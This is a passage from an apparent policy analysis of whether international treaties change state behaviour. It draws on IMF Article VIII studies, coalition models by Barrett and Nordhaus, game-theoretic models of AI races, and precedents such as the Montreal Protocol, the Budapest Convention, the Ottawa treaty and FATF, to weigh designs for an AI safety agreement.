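Here μ and ε stand for everything unmeasured. If they are uncorrelated, an ordinary regression estimates the treaty's effect correctly. If a commitment to open markets makes a government both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict, μ and ε are negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression attributes the effect of that commitment to the treaty. For signatories, von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1. After correcting for it, the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage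 points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year. On this view, Article VIII mainly screens for governments that would have complied anyway.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005), a reply in the same issue of the journal, pointed out that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that do not intend to comply stay out, and those that join try harder to keep their promise when circumstances change. A government might also lift its restrictions early because it is preparing to sign, which would make part of the change before signing an effect of the treaty.

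Their harsher, technical criticism was that von Stein's model included a variable that equalled one only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing perfectly and made the estimates unreliable. When they reran the model with the two correlations set to zero, which switches off the correction for selection, the estimate for the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between von Stein's results and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, such as how each allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

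Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares each signatory with a very similar country that did not sign. They looked at six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, and found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 cases. To capture political will, they also matched countries on openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

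Matching can account only for factors that researchers have measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, illustrate this with an American experiment on voter turnout. A researcher had used matching to estimate how telephone calls affected turnout. When others applied the same method to people on the call list whom nobody had called, it still gave a 5.6-point difference in turnout, although the true effect had to be zero.

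Braumoeller and colleagues returned to modelling both decisions together, but with weaker assumptions about how the unmeasured factors were related. They estimated that acceptance made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely in the countries that signed, and that the effect lasted about a decade. They also estimated that signing would have changed the behaviour of the other countries by 10.5 points, so the countries that stayed out were those that would have had to change most. This supports both sides, because the treaty screened governments and also constrained them somewhat.

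Their model assumes that the policies of neighbouring countries affect a government's restrictions only by making it more likely to sign. This is debatable, because neighbours could easily influence currency policy directly. Still, a small, lasting effect is the most plausible reading of the four studies. An effect of that size also lies within the wide interval that Simmons and Hopkins reported, so the later estimates conflict less than the headline figures suggest.

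Article VIII is therefore modest evidence that a hard obligation can influence governments without formal penalties. But the IMF consulted its members every year and could see whether they restricted payments, and foreign companies that were not getting paid had reason to complain. If a government let an AI developer neglect the security of its model weights, other countries might not find out until someone had stolen them.

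### Which treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) reports a ten-year review of the evidence on treaties in general, led by Steven Hoffman, a global health researcher at York University in Canada. The team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records (Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders). Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically (interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*).

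Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, according to York University's YFile, and the studies associated it with more child labour. Repressive governments may have signed it for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little would happen if they ignored it.

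The team also compared the design features that negotiators can choose. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion seemed able to make treaties more effective, but complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules did not. The team probably did not find this pattern just by trying many comparisons, because it had already planned to compare treaties by policy area and strength of enforcement in its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*.

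The finding on enforcement is an association and may not be causal, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep. A meta-analysis also inherits the flaws of the studies it combines, and many of those faced the same difficulty as the research on Article VIII. The team found that effective treaties worked by changing what governments regarded as normal rather than through slower legal processes. That leaves some room for softer agreements, although Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, still advise policymakers to consider enforcement.

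An earlier study by Hoffman's group, *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, is closer to AI safety because it concerns a treaty that asks governments to regulate powerful companies. Worldwide cigarette consumption was already falling when countries adopted the convention in 2003, and the study found no significant change in the rate of decline afterward. Other research shows that many of the convention's policies do reduce smoking when governments fully carry them out. Similarly, good domestic rules on AI could work while a treaty recommending them added little, if the governments that followed it would have acted anyway.

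### Digital agreements and safety duties

Economists have begun to study whether digital trade rules increase digital trade, exports of services or trade within global supply chains, and Burri and colleagues cite several such studies from 2022 and 2023. The results would not show whether governments supervise AI developers. The selection problem applies here too, since countries that already trade a lot online are more likely to negotiate digital chapters.

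DEPA's effect on trade would be difficult to detect because its three founders also belong to the CPTPP, and any change in trade between them could come from either agreement. South Korea and Costa Rica are better test cases because neither belongs to the CPTPP, but neither has been in DEPA for long. DEPA's members could provide more direct evidence by publishing the lists of laws that applicants have to change during admission, which would let anyone count the reforms that membership required. Some governments might have made the same reforms without DEPA, though.

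The success of trade treaties is a poor guide to AI safety because much of it depends on features that safety duties lack. When a country raises a tariff in breach of an agreement, it hurts particular exporters, who notice at once and complain to their government, which can respond with a tariff of its own. Lax supervision of an AI developer may hurt nobody for years and then hurt people in many countries at once, and other governments could not sensibly respond by relaxing their own supervision. An AI safety agreement would be closer to treaties on security or the environment, which have had weaker results, even if trade ministries negotiated it as part of a trade agreement.

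Averages across a hundred or more countries also give little guidance on the few governments that host frontier developers. A small effect like the one Braumoeller and colleagues found for Article VIII adds up across many similar governments but does not show how any one of them would behave.

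## What models of coalitions predict

Economists have modelled how a government decides whether to join a treaty, which is hard to learn from statistical averages. Their models compare what a state gets inside the treaty with what it would get outside. Most of this work concerns pollution, which resembles AI safety in that one country's restraint benefits the others whether or not they restrain themselves.

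*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving.

### Ten states and one safety measure

A simplified version of Barrett's model has ten identical states. Each can take a safety measure that costs it 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 7, so none acts. If all ten acted, each would have a net gain of 20.

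Now suppose some of the states form a coalition and decide together. Each measure costs 10. It brings a coalition of three a total of 9, so they do not act, but it brings a coalition of four 12, so they do.

| States taking the measure | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders |

The coalition of four holds together because, if one member left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as a carrot and a stick, in which members do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, although doing less hurts them too.

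A fifth state has no such reason to join. Outside, it gets 12 and gives up nothing. If it joined, it would get 15 and give up 10, leaving 5, so it stays out even though the agreement is open to it. In the terms of *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), the coalition is internally stable, because no member gains by leaving, and externally stable, because no outsider gains by joining. Together, the ten states gain 80 of a possible 200.

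With 100 such states the coalition would still have four members, because its size depends only on the cost and the benefit. Barrett found that these agreements can do little when many countries share a problem. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In a version where ten identical countries choose how heavily to tax carbon, they split into five pairs, and the average carbon price is only a fifth of the efficient level.

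Joining is easier in the model than in DEPA, where every member can block an applicant. Removing that veto would speed up entry for governments that already want to join, but would not persuade the others.

### A benefit for members only

Suppose that members also receive a club benefit worth d to each of them, such as shared research. If k states are already acting, an outsider gets 3k. If it joins, it gets 3(k + 1) from the measures, pays 10 and receives d. It therefore joins when

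3(k + 1) − 10 + d ≥ 3k, which simplifies to d ≥ 7.

The threshold of 7 is the cost of the measure minus the state's own benefit from it. The number of existing members cancels out. Open accession lets outsiders join, but the club benefit gives them a reason to. If d is 6, the coalition stays at four even if accession remains open indefinitely. If d is 7 or more, the fifth state joins, and so do the other five.

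Scholefield and colleagues collect several proposed club benefits for AI. Members could pool money and talent in a joint research laboratory, or share the gains from advanced AI. An international organisation could also certify states that meet safety standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. They note that this would be a powerful incentive if the United States and China adopted it. A group without those two countries would have much less AI trade to withhold.

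Some club benefits grow with the club's membership. If access to each member's market is worth 1, a club of four offers a newcomer only 4, which is too little to make it join, but a club of seven offers 7, and the remaining three states join. This is a coordination game, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains that trade sanctions against outsiders can turn the decision to join a treaty into a coordination game. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019) concludes that linking trade to a shared problem can achieve no more than this. That is still an improvement, because the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, as Barrett argued in a lecture on climate treaties. But a club that starts below the size at which other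 states want to join may never reach it.

Nordhaus argues that an effective penalty has to come from outside the treaty's subject. If members can punish a defector only by cutting their own efforts on the shared problem, they also hurt themselves. DEPA's penalties have a similar weakness, since the winner of a dispute can suspend only DEPA benefits. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

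In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, none joined the club when the tariff was zero. In one example, the carbon price was $25 a ton and the other high-income countries were already in the club. The United States was $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there was no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off joining if the tariff was 4%.

These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that members profit from small tariffs, because large buyers can push down the price of their imports, which gives members a reason to carry out the threat. The second is that outsiders do not retaliate. A group of middle-sized states that put tariffs on the United States or China would profit much less and would have to expect retaliation.

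A narrower penalty would be easier to defend but might achieve little. Nordhaus rejected duties based on the carbon content of imports, partly because much pollution comes from goods that are not traded internationally. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity. The AI equivalent would be a ban on uncertified models in members' markets. A ban would hurt a developer that sells worldwide, but it would hardly affect a laboratory that works for its own government or keeps its best models for internal research.

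Trade threats can work between large economies. The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, lost the resulting WTO case, and lifted the tariffs in 2003, shortly before the EU was due to retaliate against politically sensitive products such as Florida citrus fruit (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

### Minimum-participation clauses

A minimum-participation clause sets how many states must join a treaty before it takes effect. The e-commerce agreement, for example, requires 45.

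Such a clause seems to solve the problem of the ten states. If the treaty required all ten, each would get 20 by joining and nothing by staying out, because the treaty would fail without it, so all ten would join.

But the threat is hard to believe. If one state refused, the other nine could amend the clause and go ahead, and each would get 17 instead of nothing. The state that refused would get 27. Barrett emphasises that governments often renegotiate, which may make full cooperation impossible to sustain among three or more countries. A clause requiring four states is believable, because three would lose by going ahead alone. It protects the founders from acting with too few partners, but it does not enlarge the coalition.

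A high threshold also strengthens the bargaining position of the last states to join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, but these limits became binding only after a substantial number of countries had ratified it. Barrett found that this threshold did little to change behaviour. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their land and forests. More countries took part as a result, but the treaty achieved less.

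### When the least careful actor decides

In the ten-state example, every measure adds the same benefit, as cuts in greenhouse gases roughly do. Economists call a good of this kind additive. Other goods depend on the weakest contribution. If neighbours build a sea wall in sections, for example, the water comes in at the lowest section.

Suppose the safety measure still costs each state 10, but each receives 30 if all ten states take it and nothing otherwise. A coalition of four would now lose 40 in total. If nine states acted, however, the tenth would gain 20 by joining them and nothing by refusing, so it would have no reason to free-ride. A clause requiring all ten to join would also be credible, because nine states would gain nothing by going ahead without the tenth. States can solve this problem without penalties if they trust one another to act, but a partial agreement is useless.

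The candidate AI safety obligations fall into different classes:

| Obligation | How states' efforts combine | What a partial group achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks | They mostly add up | Others can compare and copy each published plan |
| Reporting serious incidents | They add up | Others can learn from each report |
| Giving official testers access | Mixed | Protection against the models it tests, none against the rest |
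| Securing model weights | The least careful holder of each model decides | Little, if someone outside the group guards a copy badly |
| Limiting training | The least careful frontier developer largely decides | Little, unless it includes the leading developers |

Incident reporting is the commitment best suited to a small group. Each new member makes it more valuable, and members can keep the reports among themselves, which creates a modest club benefit. Testing is only partly suited to a small group, because one institute's good method can serve every country but a single untested model can still do harm.

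A limit on training can reduce risk even if it doesn't bind every developer. If two developers above the limit are more dangerous than one, restraining either of them helps. Slowing the leader can also slow its rivals if they learn from its work.

States may also be unsure where the danger begins. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that countries can coordinate to avoid a catastrophe when they know the threshold that triggers it and the benefits of avoiding it are high enough, but that uncertainty about the threshold usually makes coordination collapse. Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so governments that agree there is a danger may each still hope that using a little more compute is safe.

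### Breadth and depth

Suppose that the club benefit is worth 3 to each member, and that governments can choose among three versions of the safety measure:

- The strict version costs 10 and gives every state 3. An outsider needs a club benefit of 7 to join, so only four states take part, and the measures bring the ten states a net 80.
- A milder version costs 4 and gives every state 2. An outsider needs a club benefit of only 2, so all ten join, for a net 160.
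- A token version costs 1 and gives every state 0.5. All ten join, but the net gain is only 40, half of what the four strict states achieved.

The best terms are therefore the strictest that countries will accept to get the club's benefits. Nordhaus's results follow the same pattern. When the club required a carbon price of $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even at the highest tariff tested, 10%. At medium tariffs, requiring $100 led to a lower average global carbon price than requiring $50, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff rather than join.

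Barrett favours "broad but shallow" treaties where the total cost of a task falls as more countries share it, as with climate change. The same reasoning could apply to incident reporting. It fails for limits on training, because a limit mild enough for every government to accept would probably not restrict the most dangerous models.

Starting shallow with many members has an advantage if the club benefit grows with size. If access to each member's market is worth 1, a club of ten founded on the milder measure could later adopt the strict one, because a state that left would save 7 but lose access to nine markets. A club of four that began with the strict measure could offer a fifth state access to only four markets, which is too little to make joining worthwhile.

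The argument for starting with deep commitments is that members must consent to later changes. Members that joined because the terms were easy may refuse to tighten them, and if amendments need unanimity, the least willing member can block any change. Strict founding terms are equally hard to weaken. DEPA's founders took a middle course by strengthening their data rules while the agreement still had only three members.

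Separate agreements can avoid part of the trade-off. Barrett's 2008 article recommends replacing a single climate treaty with linked agreements on individual gases and industries, each enforced by the most suitable means, because a single treaty is only as enforceable as its weakest part. AI commitments could be split in a similar way, with many states joining an agreement on incident reporting and the states that host frontier developers signing a separate treaty to limit training. States would have to be able to join each module separately, which DEPA does not allow.

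### Models of AI races and agreements

Recent models of AI competition mostly have two players and are used to study whether those players can stop racing. The conclusions depend heavily on what the players are assumed to want.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that countries care about their capability relative to a rival's. In its model, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so both cut safety work to the minimum. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each country 5 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, so a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. It infers that rational states would probably need little enforcement.

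A treaty needs penalties if a government would want to win the AI race, but if the government believes that even the winner faces disaster, the treaty mainly needs to give each side reliable information about the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the choice between racing and pausing depends on four variables: the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled system, and uncertainty about the technology.

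*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends on how far the more capable company is ahead of safety research, so the less careful company sets the risk for both. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

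Whether two companies race depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can settle at the speed of safety research, and racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slowed down temporarily while its rival kept racing earned slightly less than by racing (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of initial profit). Neither company would slow down alone, but both would be better off if they slowed down together. An agreement would probably be most useful in this range, because each company needs only to be confident that the other will slow down too.

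Secrecy weakens that confidence. When the companies could hide new models before releasing them, restraint in the middle range survived only if the delay was short enough, since a longer delay let a cheater build a bigger lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track unreleased models. A treaty that gave official testers access before release could serve the same purpose.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines what it would take for two countries to sustain a pause when one is six months behind the other. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races secretly and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If the cheater is caught in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the cheater's average payoff is then about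 2.5, the same as from pausing.

Monitoring costs money, and a country will accept it only if it costs less than the 1.5 gained by cooperating. Monitoring becomes more expensive during the pause because computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months two years later, so monitors must detect cheating faster. In Gan's example the pause becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, or after 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same verified safety research. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the research commitment, would make the pause last 31.8 months. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

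Gan states that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, so the months are illustrations, not forecasts. The more useful general finding is that a fixed inspection schedule becomes inadequate as computing power grows. An AI treaty would need inspections that become more frequent over time, or set dates for renegotiating the schedule.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would raise its chance of winning the AI race. An agreement based only on verification may be unstable if members believe one of them could suddenly abandon it and resume racing. The more an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more stable it is, because a state that left would give up more security.

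These models contribute little on open accession because they include almost no parties that could accede. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that a real race may involve companies and smaller states as well as two great powers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows any number of players and notes that violations are easier to observe when there are few players, although setting up and verifying each deal still takes resources. None of these models includes a group of middle powers that makes rules while the two leaders stay outside.

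### What the models leave out

Real states are unequal, which matters especially for AI. Suppose that seven of the ten states host no frontier developers, so signing costs each of them only 0.5 and their restraint makes nobody safer. A club benefit of 1 brings in all seven. The three states that host developers still face a cost of 10 and would need a club benefit of 7 to join, so they stay out. The agreement then covers 70% of the states without reducing the risk.

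Nordhaus's model assumes that each country maximises its own economic welfare, and it leaves out partisan and ideological motives. Costa Rica gave up its CPTPP bid under pressure from farmers, and AI developers could block a safety treaty in the same way. The club benefit may therefore have to reach the groups that can prevent ratification.

In the simple model, a state leaves as soon as it would gain by leaving. Reputation can give it a reason to stay, because, as Barrett notes, breaking a treaty can make it harder to enter later ones. The IMF's rule on payments had a modest effect despite carrying no formal penalty, which is consistent with this. Finus (2004) surveys coalition models and covers both reputation and differences between countries.

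The prediction of tiny coalitions also depends on technical assumptions. With different cost curves, stable coalitions can be of any size. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) analyses climate agreements as games that continue over time. In one such model, a treaty that limits emissions but leaves investment in clean technology to each country can attract many more members than one that covers both.

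Governments may also learn that the danger is greater than they thought. If an accident raised each state's benefit from the safety measure from 3 to 4, the club benefit needed to attract an outsider would fall from 7 to 6. But without a club benefit, the stable coalition would shrink from four members to three, because three states would then be enough to make acting worthwhile.

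## Earlier treaties that started without every major power

In the simple coalition model, a small group grows only if the benefits it offers newcomers outweigh the burdens of joining. Four regimes outside digital trade provide a rough check on that prediction: the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the Ottawa treaty against landmines, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. All four began with at least one major power outside.

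| | Montreal Protocol | Budapest Convention | Ottawa treaty | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1987 | 2001 | 1997 | 1989 |
| Founders | United States, European Community and others | Council of Europe members, United States, Japan and others | Canada, Norway, Austria and other middle powers | G7, European Commission and eight others |
| Major powers outside at first | China, India | Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India | Russia, China, India |
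| What members gain | Trade in the chemicals; money and extra time for poorer states | Faster help with electronic evidence; training | Help with clearing mines; reputation | A say in the standards |
| How others check compliance | Yearly data, trade licences, a committee | A committee of the parties | Yearly reports; surveys by campaigners | Peer review and public lists |
| What outsiders did | All joined | Many copied the laws; Russia promoted a rival treaty | Stopped most trade in mines; some kept using them | Most adopted the standards; Iran and North Korea did not |

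### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 about two dozen governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Unlike DEPA, the protocol could not take effect with only a few small states, because it required eleven ratifications from states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption.

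The founders of the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the original rules. Each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing them from non-parties. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but dropped the idea as impractical. The current version of the article extends the import ban to chemicals that the parties added later.

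These trade rules depended more on a country's conduct than on whether it had joined the treaty. A country outside the treaty could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it respected the same limits and had supplied data to prove it. The parties considered Colombia under this clause, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, kept to the limits voluntarily, partly to avoid the trade measures.

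The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to meet each limit, but it did not guarantee them funding, which China and India wanted. In 1990 the members created a fund, with contributions from industrial countries, for the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN country was a member.

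Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production and trade of controlled chemicals every year and, according to WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, must license imports and exports. When a member misses a target, a committee usually offers help before it considers suspending the member's rights. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, and foreign donors then paid to close the factories. Members have also expanded the agreement beyond its original eight chemicals. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) has separate articles on several more groups, including hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do little harm to ozone.

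The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four regimes, but it is a poor precedent for a group without the United States and China, because the United States led it. American officials had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and pushed for deep cuts in the negotiations. They estimated that the benefits of the cuts, mainly from preventing skin cancer, would be many times the cost even if no other country followed. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. In the ten-state model, a state in this position acts without any club, because its own benefit exceeds its cost. The trade ban was also credible because the founders already made and bought most of the world's CFCs.

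### The Budapest Convention

Parties to the Budapest Convention must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. The Council of Europe's members drafted the convention with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Other states can join only by invitation, under the unanimity rule that the Council later reused for its Framework Convention on AI. Under a rule from 2013, an invitation lapses after five years, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime of 23 November 2001* (2022).

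The convention has kept growing despite the veto. In July 2026 it had 82 parties, and 13 other states held invitations to join (Council of Europe, *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026)). The latest party, Papua New Guinea, acceded in May (Council of Europe, *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026)). Growth has recently been fast for a treaty of its age, with at least 13 states acceding between December 2023 and May 2026, according to the dates in the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Ireland and South Africa signed more than twenty years ago but have still not ratified.

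Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gain a legal basis for requesting evidence from one another in any criminal case, not only hacking cases. This benefit grows as more countries join, because police can obtain data from each new member. Members also sit on the committee that interprets the convention, help negotiate later protocols, and may get priority for training. The Council of Europe says private companies seem more willing to cooperate with the police of member states. It also claims that joining has no disadvantages, but it is promoting its own treaty.

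The convention's compliance checks are light. An applicant first shows a law or draft law that follows the convention, so the accession procedure, like DEPA's, favours states that already comply. Once states have joined, the committee assesses how they apply particular articles but cannot penalise them. States have also been slower to accept deeper duties. The Second Protocol, which lets police in one country order subscriber data directly from a company in another, opened for signature in May 2022. By July 2026, 52 states had signed it, but only Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it.

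The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime probably had its widest effect as a model for national laws. In January 2013, 70 states had criminal laws matching most of the convention's list of offences, and by December 2025 there were 134, according to the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026). By then 97 states were parties, signatories or invitees, so at least 37 states had such laws with no formal tie to the treaty, compared with at least 13 in 2013.

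The Council's own cybercrime office made this count and calls it a cursory overview. The count cannot show how many states would have passed similar laws without the treaty, since every country faced growing computer crime. Nor can it separate the treaty's influence from that of the Council's training programmes, in which 186 states have taken part. The more intrusive rules also spread less. Only 104 states had most of the convention's special police powers over electronic evidence, including 12 of 42 in Asia. In digital trade clauses, too, subjects have spread more easily than firm duties.

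Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 and could have signed without an invitation, but it objected to an article that lets police access some data stored abroad without asking the other government. China objected to joining a treaty it had not helped to write. Russia instead proposed a UN convention, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Its definitions largely follow the Budapest Convention's, although its scope is broader, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Russia had wanted it to cover "extremism" and "subversion", but the adopted text is about hacking and fraud (Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*).

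The UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia and China signed there, according to the status list in the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. India signed in September 2026, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, not including the United States, but only three of the 40 ratifications that the treaty needs. Those three came from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and Qatar declared that it would not be bound by three of the articles on crimes. Members have not even agreed how their future conference will work. In January 2026 they failed to settle the role of campaign groups and other outside organisations, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol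 to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

Major powers that cannot shape an agreement may therefore respond by creating their own. The rival UN treaty has done less damage to the Budapest Convention than the convention's supporters might have feared. Accessions to the convention sped up while states were negotiating the UN treaty, and its definitions are in the UN text that Russia and China signed. But the UN treaty could still change. Propp warns that a January 2027 meeting on whether to negotiate a protocol gives Russia another chance to pursue its original aims.

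### The Ottawa treaty

The Ottawa treaty is the only one of the four that began without the United States, Russia and China. UN talks on anti-personnel mines, which worked by consensus, had produced only partial limits by 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban. Canada, Norway, Austria and other middle powers prepared the text with a coalition of campaign groups, and allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

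The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations. Parties must destroy their stocks of antipersonnel mines within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. Members can get help with clearance, but donors also pay for clearance in countries outside the treaty, so the benefit reserved for members is small. Most governments seem to have joined because they thought the weapon indefensible or wanted to be seen as thinking so. Each party reports yearly on its stocks and minefields, and campaigners publish *Landmine Monitor*, which surveys every country, including those that never joined.

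The evidence on how the Mine Ban Treaty affected states that did not join is mixed. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Open international trade in the mines has almost ended. China says that it exports none and has destroyed most of its stock. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty changed what even the most powerful states regarded as acceptable.

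The American record only partly supports the idea that the Mine Ban Treaty influenced countries that did not join. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, last used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and last produced them in 1997. Most of this restraint came before the treaty, so the campaign against mines may have caused both. A better sign of the treaty's influence came in 2014, when the Obama administration promised to follow its main rules everywhere except Korea. The Trump administration cancelled that policy in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine since its 2022 invasion, and India and Pakistan laid mines along their border in 2001 and 2002. Countries outside the treaty gave up mines when they had little use for them, and several returned to them when they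 fought or expected to fight.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia uses. Ukraine, another party, tried to suspend its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state at war withdraw before the war ends. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay. The five states that left are only about 3% of the parties, but they are among the members whose defence the ban restricts most.

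The same argument would apply to an AI agreement wherever it limited something of military value. A government under threat might leave a treaty that capped training while its rival trained freely. It would have much less reason to leave a treaty on incident reports, because reporting incidents does not weaken its defences.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries and the European Commission created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, 2026). Its recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, are not legally binding. Governments write them into domestic law, and experts from other countries review the law and how well it works. More than 200 jurisdictions take part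 through FATF and its regional bodies (FATF, 2026).

FATF uses two public lists to enforce its reviews. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix specific weaknesses by agreed dates (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). The black list is for countries that do not cooperate, and FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. The grey list imposes no formal restriction, but foreign banks may close accounts or refuse payments because customers from listed countries cost more to check. Most of the enforcement therefore comes from banks acting in their own interest.

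In 2000 FATF put Russia, then a non-member, on an earlier blacklist of 23 countries and territories. Russia passed a money-laundering law, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF the following year. All 23 had left the list by 2006. Since they had all faced the same threat, this is fairly good evidence that listing can change laws, although some governments may have been planning reforms anyway. China joined FATF in 2007. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine.

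*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, gives the best-known estimate of how grey-listing affects capital inflows. It covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which were grey-listed. Comparing listed and unlisted countries directly would mislead, because countries with weak rules may attract less capital for other reasons. Kida and Paetzold therefore started with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a method that discards variables that predict little. They ran it once to predict capital inflows and once to predict listing, then controlled for every variable that either run kept.

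The paper found that listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. The estimate ranged from 4.8% to 8.2% depending on how many quarters around the listing were counted. Because the paper measures quarterly inflows against quarterly GDP, a country with an annual output of $100 billion would lose about $1.9 billion a quarter around the time of listing, not $7.6 billion. Listed periods made up only about 0.7% of the data, and inflows partly recovered soon after listing.

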